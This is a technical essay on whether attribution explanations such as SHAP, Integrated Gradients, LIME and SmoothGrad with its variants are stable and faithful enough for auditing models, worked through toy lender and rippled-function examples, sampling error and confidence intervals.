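# Whether attribution explanations are stable enough to support audits of model behavior

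## What an audit would take from an attribution explanation

An attribution explanation scores each input feature or internal component of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to an output. The features might be income and debts in a loan model, or pixels in an image classifier, where a heat map of the scores is called a saliency map. Researchers developed attribution methods because nobody can tell how a large neural network works by reading its parameters. Companies now also use these methods to explain automated decisions in regulated fields. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, warns of harm when people use plausible but inaccurate explanations to contest a refusal or check fairness.

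*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand. In an audit of model behavior, an independent party therefore tests a claim about what a model does against a standard fixed in advance, using evidence that someone else could check. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI system audits, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely, which made them more like evaluations than audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that auditors should set their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company has picked, and that procedures should be reproducible wherever feasible. Attribution can fail both requirements, because scores that differ on a second run are hard to reproduce, and a company that chooses among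 methods after seeing the results partly determines the finding.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) shows how attribution is meant to be used in an audit. Its method first suppresses concepts that a clinical text classifier must not use, then scores each remaining concept by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's output. The scores serve as evidence of "what the trained model actually used".

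An auditor reading such a list might draw one of three conclusions:

- The model uses feature X. The risk is a false alarm: X has a high score and the model's output does not depend on it.
- The model does not use feature X. The risk is missed reliance, which is probably the worse error when X is something like ethnicity, because the audit then clears a model that it should have stopped.
- The model relies on X more than on Y. The risk is a wrong order, which matters wherever a lender must state its main reasons for a refusal.

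### Five methods and one small model

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 10 · min(income, collateral) + 8 · min(years, 1)

Income and collateral are multiples of the loan, and years is the time at the current address. The model also takes a postcode, as a number, but does not use it. An applicant with income 1, collateral 3 and 2 years at the address gets 10 + 8 = 18 points. Since the formula is the whole model, we know exactly which inputs it uses.

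The plain gradient, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output f moves when someone nudges feature i. For this applicant, income gets 10 points per unit. Collateral already exceeds income and years already exceeds 1, so small nudges to either do nothing and both get 0. (SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the input.)

Integrated Gradients came partly as a repair for such zeros. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function with the same shape as the years term to show that the gradient can give nothing to the only feature that moved the output. Their method picks a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

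φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of all zeros, income gets 10, years gets 8 and collateral gets 0, because income is smaller than collateral at every step along the line.

LIME makes perturbed copies of the input, runs the model f on them, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, that gives more weight to copies closer to the input. It chooses g to minimize L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g fits f under the weighting π, and Ω penalizes complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores. If we use all sixteen ways of setting the lender's features to zero, halve a copy's weight for every feature zeroed, and drop the penalty, income and collateral each get a score of 6.7 and years gets 8.

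SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how far the expected output moves when feature i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Users normally fill in the unknown features from background data. If we use zeros instead, to match the other methods, income and collateral get 5 points each, because whichever is added second adds all 10 points.

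Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, an image model whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps, so it has no row in the table below. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the heat map as ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of a late layer, and αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. ReLU turns negative values into zero. If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their activations are 2 and 1 has a heat map value of 0.8.

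| Method | Income | Collateral | Years | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (points per unit) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8 | 0 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but an auditor could still draw a wrong conclusion from any of them. Someone who concludes from Integrated Gradients that the model does not use collateral is wrong, because the applicant would lose 10 points without it. Someone who concludes from SHAP that this applicant's score depends on years is right if the comparison is with zero years, but wrong if the question is whether a few months more or less would matter. Income ranks above years under Integrated Gradients but below it under SHAP and LIME. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the problem with the minimum function themselves and called the choice between answers "somewhat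 subjective".

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. An applicant with income 1, collateral 1 and one year at the address also scores 18. If that applicant is the baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give every feature an attribution of 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the auditor's question as a hypothesis test. Specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the chance of catching one that depends on it. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means roughly that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, the worst-case specificity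 and sensitivity of these methods add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss that ignores the model. The proof shows that for any behavior near the input and any score, some model has both, because the rest of the model can be changed between the input's neighborhood and the baseline to produce that score.

That is a worst case, and real models might behave better. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed close to chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The test is somewhat unfair to methods with a distant baseline, because their attributions cover the whole distance from that baseline rather than a small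 change. But people do use these attributions to infer whether changing a feature matters. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria "had no effect" on patient survival.

They also describe querying the model many times as a direct alternative. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries detect over 90% of dependences of a stated size, with no false alarms. An auditor who can run the model that often may not need an attribution for this question.

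### Stability, faithfulness and usefulness

An attribution's stability is how little it changes when something that should not matter changes. Faithfulness is a separate property, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a given input. Usefulness is a third property, which is whether the explanation helps a person understand the model better or do a job better. Researchers often check saliency maps against boxes that people have drawn around the object, and this rewards maps that match human expectations. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf. If the classifier does use the leaf, the map is faithful but scores worse on this check because the leaf is outside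 the box.

An auditor can learn nothing about a model from a stability figure alone, because an explainer can be perfectly stable while ignoring the model. Suppose an explainer gives 5 points to every feature, for every applicant and every model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures instability as the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a small radius, and points out that a constant explanation is optimal, with a score of exactly zero. Retraining the model would not change this explainer's output either. Yet it would give the postcode as much credit as income even if the model used only postcodes.

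Whether a faithfulness measure ranks the constant explainer last can depend on the perturbation used. Yeh and colleagues propose infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change after a perturbation. Setting the lender's four features to zero one at a time lowers the output by 10, 10, 8 and 0 points. On this test, SHAP has an infidelity of 12.5 and the constant explainer 21. Integrated Gradients does worse than the constant explainer, at 25, because it predicts no loss from removing collateral. When all four features are set to zero together, SHAP and Integrated Gradients have an infidelity of 0 and the constant explainer has 4.

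Shanklin and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is general. Any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures are infidelity; sufficiency, the drop in output when only the selected features remain (smaller is better); and comprehensiveness, the drop when those features are deleted (larger is better). The lender's model shows this for the last two. Keeping only years lowers the applicant's score by 10 points and keeping only income lowers it by 18, so sufficiency favors years as the explanation. Deleting years lowers the score by 8 and deleting income lowers it by 10, so comprehensiveness favors income. An auditor has to choose a measure, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the auditor must justify that choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

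An unstable attribution can also be faithful to the model. For an applicant with income 1 and collateral 1.05, the gradient is 10 for income and 0 for collateral. If collateral drops to 0.95, the gradient becomes 0 for income and 10 for collateral, although the score only falls from 18 to 17.5. The attribution should reverse here, because collateral now limits the score. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, make the same point with a small neural network. Slightly perturbed inputs kept their predicted class, but for some of them the network's internal activations changed greatly and came to resemble those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behavior differs, and they divide the change in the attribution by the change in the activations or the output. But distance between activations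 is only a proxy for a change in behavior. The lender's formula shows that change directly, while someone would have to demonstrate it for a large network.

### Four things that can vary

When two attributions for the same decision differ, an auditor needs to know what changed between them.

Two attribution explanations of the same prediction may differ only because of random sampling. LIME and most SHAP software draw perturbations at random, so scores vary slightly between runs, and drawing more samples shrinks the difference. The explanations may instead differ because of their settings, such as the baseline or LIME's weighting. More samples do not remove this difference, because each setting defines a different quantity. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂ from a baseline of (0, 0)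 and gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey regard this as correct behavior as long as the researcher reports the baseline, and their proposed checklist asks for the baseline, sample sizes and random seeds.

When two explanations differ, the input may have changed slightly, and the auditor then needs to know whether the model's behavior changed too. The explanations may also come from different models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Each ranking might be perfectly faithful to its own model, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether the claim concerns one deployed model or the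 procedure that produced it.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, an older discipline, varies all of a model's inputs over stated ranges and divides the output's variance among single inputs and their combinations. It is a useful standard for judging attribution methods because its practitioners report uncertainty, measure interactions separately, and test their estimators on functions with known answers.

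## What averaging a gradient over noise computes

A gradient can jump while a model's output hardly moves, as it did for the applicant whose collateral fell from 1.05 to 0.95. This happens often in image classifiers. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually altered a photograph in a random direction. The total change was too small for a person to see, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed a lot. They suspected that the speckle in saliency maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", and proposed averaging it away.

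### The algorithm and its variants

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of samples n. It works like this:

1. Copy the input and add random noise to every value in the copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's output at the noisy copy.
3. Repeat both steps n times with fresh noise.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

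In symbols, feature i gets (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, where εₖ is the k-th draw of noise.

There are other ways to summarize the same n gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each one before averaging. The 2017 paper does not describe it, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that it was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Someone who ran that code with its default settings therefore computed something different from the published method. (Sensitivity analysts also use average squared gradients, to put a ceiling on an input's total index, the share of output variance it causes alone and in all its interactions.)

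VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, defined it as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad, without arguing that a variance should measure importance. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so:

SmoothGrad-Squared = VarGrad + (SmoothGrad)²

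If the average gradient is close to zero, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same values, and Hooker and colleagues report that this seems to happen for many images.

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiply every weight in the network by a random factor centered on 1, compute the gradient of each perturbed network at the original input, and average the gradients. They suggest using enough noise to reduce the network's accuracy above chance by about 5%, and say ten samples are sufficient. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input.

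In tests on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, the largest change in the attribution under small input changes fell from 0.076 for the plain gradient to 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad, a fivefold improvement in stability for FusionGrad. A faithfulness score based on correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.35, 0.36 and 0.37 respectively, with a spread of about 0.15 around each average. NoiseGrad has a further problem for an audit of one deployed model because it averages over many models that nobody deployed.

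### Where the default settings came from

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values, and about 50 samples. They judged both by eye. They compared maps from the Inception image classifier at several noise levels and thought this range balanced sharpness against the structure of the original image. Above 50 samples, they saw little further change. They also looked through 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more "visually coherent" than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background.

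"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" acknowledges that there was no ground truth for a quantitative test, that the best noise level depends on the input, and that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might truthfully show how the network decides. Its results are good evidence that people prefer the look of the smoothed maps but, as the cabbage butterfly's leaf showed, they provide little evidence about whether those maps are faithful to the network.

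The settings also do not seem to carry over to other tasks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) scores saliency maps against masks of the image regions that should matter. SmoothGrad and VarGrad both did best there with 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05, and VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad. (How many samples an estimate needs is a separate question, which depends on the precision required.)

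Noise of 10% to 20% is also larger than it sounds. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and small independent changes to all of them add up to a large distance. At 10% noise, nearly every copy is about a tenth as far from the original as an all-black image is from an all-white one. Bykov and colleagues found that the recommended noise significantly lowers classification accuracy, so the average includes gradients at images that the network puts in a different class. They hypothesize that this partly explains why SmoothGrad works, since the output changes fastest near the boundary between classes.

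### The gradient of a blurred model

As n grows, the average settles on the expected gradient over all possible noise:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∫ ∇f(x + ε) p(ε) dε

Here p is the density of the noise. Because the noise does not depend on x, it makes no difference whether we take gradients first and then average, or average the outputs first and then take the gradient:

∫ ∇f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = ∇ ∫ f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = ∇f_σ(x)

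The function f_σ(x) is the model's average output over noisy copies of x, which is f blurred with a Gaussian of width σ. As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of f_σ.

Sarpong and Commey's conditions for this swap are that f is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. The model must also have no jumps. ReLU networks qualify because they are continuous and their kinks take up no volume. A credit model built from decision trees doesn't qualify because its output changes in steps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the average is also zero, however much the model relies on an input.

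The result also holds only for signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with an absolute value inside the average, as some implementations do, and point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

There is a second way to read the limit, which is probably more useful to an auditor. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use a result called Stein's lemma to show that feature i's expected score is

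cov(xᵢ + εᵢ, f(x + ε)) / σ²

This is the slope that ordinary least squares would give feature i in a linear model fitted to the outputs at the noisy copies. LIME would compute the same slope on continuous features if it used Gaussian perturbations and no distance weights or complexity penalty. SmoothGrad therefore supports a claim of the form "within this neighborhood, the output rises on average by so much per unit of the feature". The formula contains no gradient, so an auditor who can only query a model could also estimate this slope, although Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that the regression needs more samples.

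In the lender's model, the plain gradient for an applicant with income 1 and collateral 1.05 is 10 for income and 0 for collateral. With σ = 0.1, income is still the smaller of the two in 64% of noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives 6.4 to income and 3.6 to collateral. If collateral drops to 0.95, these two scores swap, which is a much smaller change than the plain gradient's swap between 10 and 0. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove a general bound on how fast the expected attribution can change. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, so doubling the noise halves it. But the extra stability comes entirely from averaging over a wider neighborhood. With σ = 1, the original applicant's scores are 5.1 and 4.9, which hardly distinguish the input that limits this applicant from the one that does not.

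The postcode gets exactly 0 at every noise level, because the model's gradient for it is zero everywhere. SmoothGrad cannot give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores completely, but it can give a score of 0 to an input that the model relies on. For example, the function f(x) = x² has a SmoothGrad of 0 at x = 0 for every σ, because the downward slopes on one side cancel the upward slopes on the other. A model that penalizes any departure from a typical value would also get a score of 0 for that input at the typical value.

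### One function, two noise levels

Take a model with one input:

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

This is a straight line with a ripple that repeats every 0.126 units and never moves the output by more than 0.1. Its gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise shrinks the ripple's part by a known factor:

SmoothGrad = 1 + 5 · e^(−(50σ)²/2) · cos(50x)

At σ = 0.1 the factor is about 0.000004, so SmoothGrad is about 1 everywhere. At σ = 0.02 it is 0.61, and SmoothGrad still swings between about −2 and 4. Both results are exact limits, so more samples would not bring them closer together.

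At x = 0.063, SmoothGrad is −2 with the smaller noise level and 1 with the larger, so even the sign depends on σ. Both signs are correct, but for changes of different sizes. The output falls by 0.038 if x increases by 0.01 and rises by 1.03 if x increases by 1. A SmoothGrad score therefore can't be interpreted without its σ. For a loan applicant's income, someone could choose σ to match the changes that matter in practice, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a pixel.

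*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of signal processing. Taking a gradient multiplies each ripple in a function by its frequency, which is why a ripple of height 0.1 contributed 5 to the gradient. Averaging over noise damps ripples, especially fast ones. Together, the two operations let through a band of frequencies determined by σ.

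They also prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory results when σ changes. Adding a second input to the example shows this. The table gives scores for f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 4x₂ at x₁ = 0.

| Method | x₁, σ = 0.02 | x₂, σ = 0.02 | x₁, σ = 0.1 | x₂, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.03 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 21.3 | 16 | 13.5 | 16 |
| VarGrad | 5.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

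With more noise, x₂ overtakes x₁ under SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, but VarGrad ranks x₁ first at both noise levels. Taking absolute values before averaging is a small change to the code, but it raises x₁'s score at σ = 0.1 from 1.0 to 3.2.

The table also shows an error in the formula that Mehrpanah and colleagues give for squared gradients, in which fast ripples fade as σ grows. They do fade in SmoothGrad, because positive and negative gradients cancel, but squares are never negative and so cannot cancel. At σ = 0.1 the ripple still accounts for 12.5 of x₁'s score of 13.5. Squaring therefore keeps the fine detail that SmoothGrad was designed to remove and spreads it over a neighborhood.

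Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either choosing the σ whose frequency band best matches the classifier's own frequencies or using SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-Squared over noise levels from 0 to 1. Either remedy would stop two auditors from reporting different results merely because they picked different values of σ. But the even weighting of noise levels in SpectralLens is also a choice, which Mehrpanah and colleagues say they made for simplicity.

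### Two theorems from a Taylor series

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the blurring result. They wrote that "SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". Their method is to expand the gradient at a noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original input, and then average each term over the noise. Terms with an odd power of the noise average to zero. With one input, this leaves:

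SmoothGrad ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

Seo and colleagues looked for a term corresponding to smoothing but found only the original gradient and a series of higher derivatives. They concluded that no smoothing takes place.

But smoothing does not have to appear as a term of its own, because it can be what the terms add up to. In the ripple's gradient, every two further derivatives multiply the cosine by −2,500, so the series becomes:

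1 + 5 cos(50x) · [1 − (50σ)²/2 + (50σ)⁴/8 − …]

The bracket is the standard series for e^(−(50σ)²/2), the same factor as before. At σ = 0.02, its first three terms give 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, close to the exact 0.607. The first theorem therefore restates the blurring result in another notation, and the conclusion Seo and colleagues drew from it is wrong about what SmoothGrad computes. That conclusion is true in a weaker sense, because SmoothGrad smooths only the explanation and leaves the model's own gradient as rough as before.

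The series is a poor tool for calculation. At σ = 0.1, the terms in the bracket grow to about 30,000 before they begin to cancel. Stopping after the first correction gives values between −56.5 and 58.5, where the right answer is 1. Seo and colleagues say that computing the series for a real network is intractable.

The more serious problem is that the series assumes a function with several continuous derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its higher derivatives are zero inside each piece and do not exist at the kinks. If we apply the formula anyway, every correction term is zero, and SmoothGrad should equal the plain gradient at every σ. For the lender's model, which is also piecewise linear, and the applicant with income 1 and collateral 1.05, the series gives 10 and 0 at any noise level, while the true values at σ = 0.1 are 6.4 and 3.6. The whole difference comes from noisy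 copies that land on the other side of a kink, which a Taylor series around the original input does not account for.

In a footnote, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and appeal to theorems that networks can approximate smooth functions. I don't think this works, since two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different gradients. For example, x and x + 0.1 sin(50x) never differ by more than 0.1, but their gradients differ by up to 5. The blurring derivation does not need the smoothness assumption.

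Their second theorem holds up better. It states that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, because its series contains only higher derivatives. With one input, the leading term is σ² f″(x)², the noise variance times the squared curvature. The independence doesn't require smoothness or a Taylor series. Adding a linear function to a model shifts its gradient by the same amount at every point, which doesn't change the variance, so the VarGrad scores stay the same.

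For the model f = 100x₁ + x₂, the gradient is 100 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ at every noisy copy of the input. Because these gradients don't vary, VarGrad gives both inputs 0. SmoothGrad gives them 100 and 1, and SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 10,000 and 1. An auditor who treated VarGrad as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither input.

"Independent" here means independent of the gradient at the input itself. VarGrad still depends on how gradients differ across the neighborhood, so Sarpong and Commey describe it as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable. In the lender's model, with σ = 0.1, it gives income and collateral 23 each for the applicant near the kink. These values correctly indicate that the two features' roles could easily switch, but they do not show which one limits the applicant now.

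Such a score can look like a good explanation, perhaps because the inputs that matter in a deep classifier are often the ones whose gradients vary most. The linear example shows that VarGrad's definition doesn't guarantee this. Seo and colleagues conjecture that higher derivatives are related to sensible explanations, mainly because noise-averaged maps look better than raw ones. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared also did far better than SmoothGrad when Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network, though blurring complicates that comparison.

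### Other kernels and the edge of the valid range

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, put all of these averages into one framework. They start from mollification, the mathematical practice of smoothing a rough function by blurring it with a small bump, or kernel. Since nobody can work out the blurred gradient of a large network exactly, they estimate it from random samples tᵢ:

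(1/N) Σᵢ g(x − tᵢ) φ(tᵢ) / p(tᵢ)

Here g is the network's unblurred gradient, φ is the kernel and p is the distribution from which the samples come. The kernel alone determines what the estimate converges to, and p affects only how quickly it converges. Choosing a kernel is therefore part of specifying the quantity to estimate, and is separate from the sampling error that more samples reduce. SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian for φ and p, so changing σ changes both. The same framework covers NoiseGrad, which blurs over the weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which blurs over both.

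The shape of the kernel matters as well as its width. When we blur the rippled line with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged gradient stays at 1, but with uniform noise of the same standard deviation it swings between 0.6 and 1.4. Zhou, Ma and colleagues compared five kernels on four measures, and none was consistently best. For noise on the input, the unsmoothed gradient beat all five kernels on two measures, including sparseness, which is higher for maps that concentrate on few pixels. So their framework explains what smoothing does but gives little reason to prefer a particular kernel, or to smooth at all.

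A Gaussian does not strictly meet their definition of a mollifier, which requires a kernel that is zero outside some bounded region. This does not affect the limit, but the Gaussian's unbounded tails can produce invalid inputs. For example, an applicant with an income of 0.1 would have a negative income in about 31% of noisy copies at σ = 0.2. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, ran SmoothGrad on 1,000 photographs with 20% noise and 50 samples. On average, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph had some. Taking more samples cannot fix this, because the invalid values are part of the quantity that SmoothGrad estimates.

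Their correction, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, set to 0.95. The denominator is then about 2.24, which keeps at least 97.5% of the noise within range. On a scale from 0 to 255, a mid-gray pixel of 128 gets a σ of about 57, slightly more than SmoothGrad's 51. A dark pixel of 10 gets a σ of 4.5, and a black pixel gets no noise.

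AdaptGrad solves the problem it was designed for, but it makes attributions harder to compare across images. SmoothGrad with a fixed σ computes every attribution as a gradient of the same blurred model, whereas AdaptGrad's blur depends on the image, so a lighter and a darker photograph of the same object get attributions from different blurred models. Keeping each pixel within range also does not make the noisy copy a realistic photograph. In tests on the VGG16 classifier, AdaptGrad's maps scored 0.561 for sparseness, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. Zhou, Wang and colleagues concede that such measures are only indirect tests of an explanation, and that c, like the σ it replaces, is still chosen empirically.

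## Sampling error, chosen settings and confidence intervals

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred model only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies of the input. An auditor who averages gradients over 50 copies gets that gradient plus a random error. The likely size of this error is easy to calculate, but few people who publish saliency maps report it.

### The standard error of an averaged gradient

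If single gradients have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent gradients has a standard error of

SE = s / √n

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. The auditor can find s without extra model runs, because s² is the VarGrad score. VarGrad is therefore a valid measure of SmoothGrad's error, even though it is a poor measure of importance.

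For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) with σ = 0.1, the true averaged gradient is 1 and the VarGrad score is 12.5, so single gradients have a standard deviation of about 3.5. With 50 samples the standard error is 0.5, and the auditor can report only that the score is roughly 1 ± 1. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 12.5 / 0.1² = 1,250 samples.

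Ranking two inputs is harder. Suppose the model has a second input with its own ripple and a slope of 0.8, so that the true scores are 1.0 and 0.8. The noise on the two inputs is independent, so their variances add, and the estimated gap has a standard error of √(25/n). With 50 samples, the wrong input ranks first in about 39% of runs. The true gap of 0.2 equals 1.96 standard errors when n is about 2,400, but even then the 95% interval around the estimated gap would include zero in half of all runs. Excluding zero in 80% of runs takes about 4,900 samples.

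This calculation fails if the two gradients depend on each other. In the lender's model, every noisy copy of the applicant near the kink has a gradient of 10 for either income or collateral and 0 for the other. The variance of the gap is 92, twice what the formula for independent gradients gives. It is safer to compute the gap on each noisy copy and take the standard error of those gaps.

### Thousands of pixels at once

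A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so if 150,528 pixel values were tested and every true score were zero, about 7,500 intervals would still exclude zero. The highest-scoring pixels are the least trustworthy, because picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. If every true score were zero, the standard error were 0.5 and the errors were independent, the highest of the 150,528 estimated scores would be about 2.2, more than twice the score of a pixel whose true score is 1.

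The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. Each interval must then extend about 5.1 standard errors to either side, so keeping it as narrow as it was before the correction takes nearly seven times as many samples.

That is less than one might fear for 150,528 tests, because the cost grows only with the logarithm of their number. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose passages for a language model to read, proves a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every one of n estimated Shapley values is at most

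B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2ε

Here M is the number of random orderings, B limits how much one passage can change the value of a set, and ε is the largest error in the approximate function that assigns those values. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 items to 150,528 multiplies the number of orderings needed by only 2.6. But M does not appear in the second term, so sampling more orderings does not reduce the error from ε.

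### Random seeds and chosen settings

Drawing more samples also does not remove the variation that comes from specification choices, such as the noise level or baseline. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made an early systematic study of how much seeds and settings affect heat maps. Their four classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classifiers labeled correctly. For each photograph they made a reference heat map, changed one thing, and measured the structural similarity of the new map to the old, which is 1 for identical images. Besides SmoothGrad and LIME, they tested Sliding Patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the output, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small blur that destroys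 the prediction.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 samples to 100–800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sliding Patch: 29 pixels wide to 5–53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sliding Patch: 53 pixels wide to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

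The differences for SmoothGrad and LIME are sampling error. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad's maps above 50 samples, but a similarity of 0.64 suggests that they missed a good deal by eye. Sliding Patch involves no random sampling, so its standard error is zero, but its maps changed about as much as the others when the patch width changed. Changing SmoothGrad's σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 also altered its maps considerably.

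The robust classifiers mostly had steadier maps, so some of the instability comes from the classifier rather than the explanation method. (They were also less accurate: 56% for the robust ResNet-50, against 76% for the ordinary one.)

Bansal and colleagues also compared how much seeds and settings affect the insertion score, which measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-scoring pixels are added to a blank image. Changing the number of segments into which LIME divides the image affected this score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. I think this ratio is misleading for an audit of a single decision, because they first averaged the score over all 1,735 images. Averaging shrinks independent seed effects by a factor of about 42 but preserves any shift that a setting causes in every image. For one image, the ratio is probably closer to 3.

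*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) reports that the average accuracy scores of most methods barely changed across three random seeds, and concludes that its own framework is robust to randomness. The same averaging may account for this stability, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual explanations change a lot.

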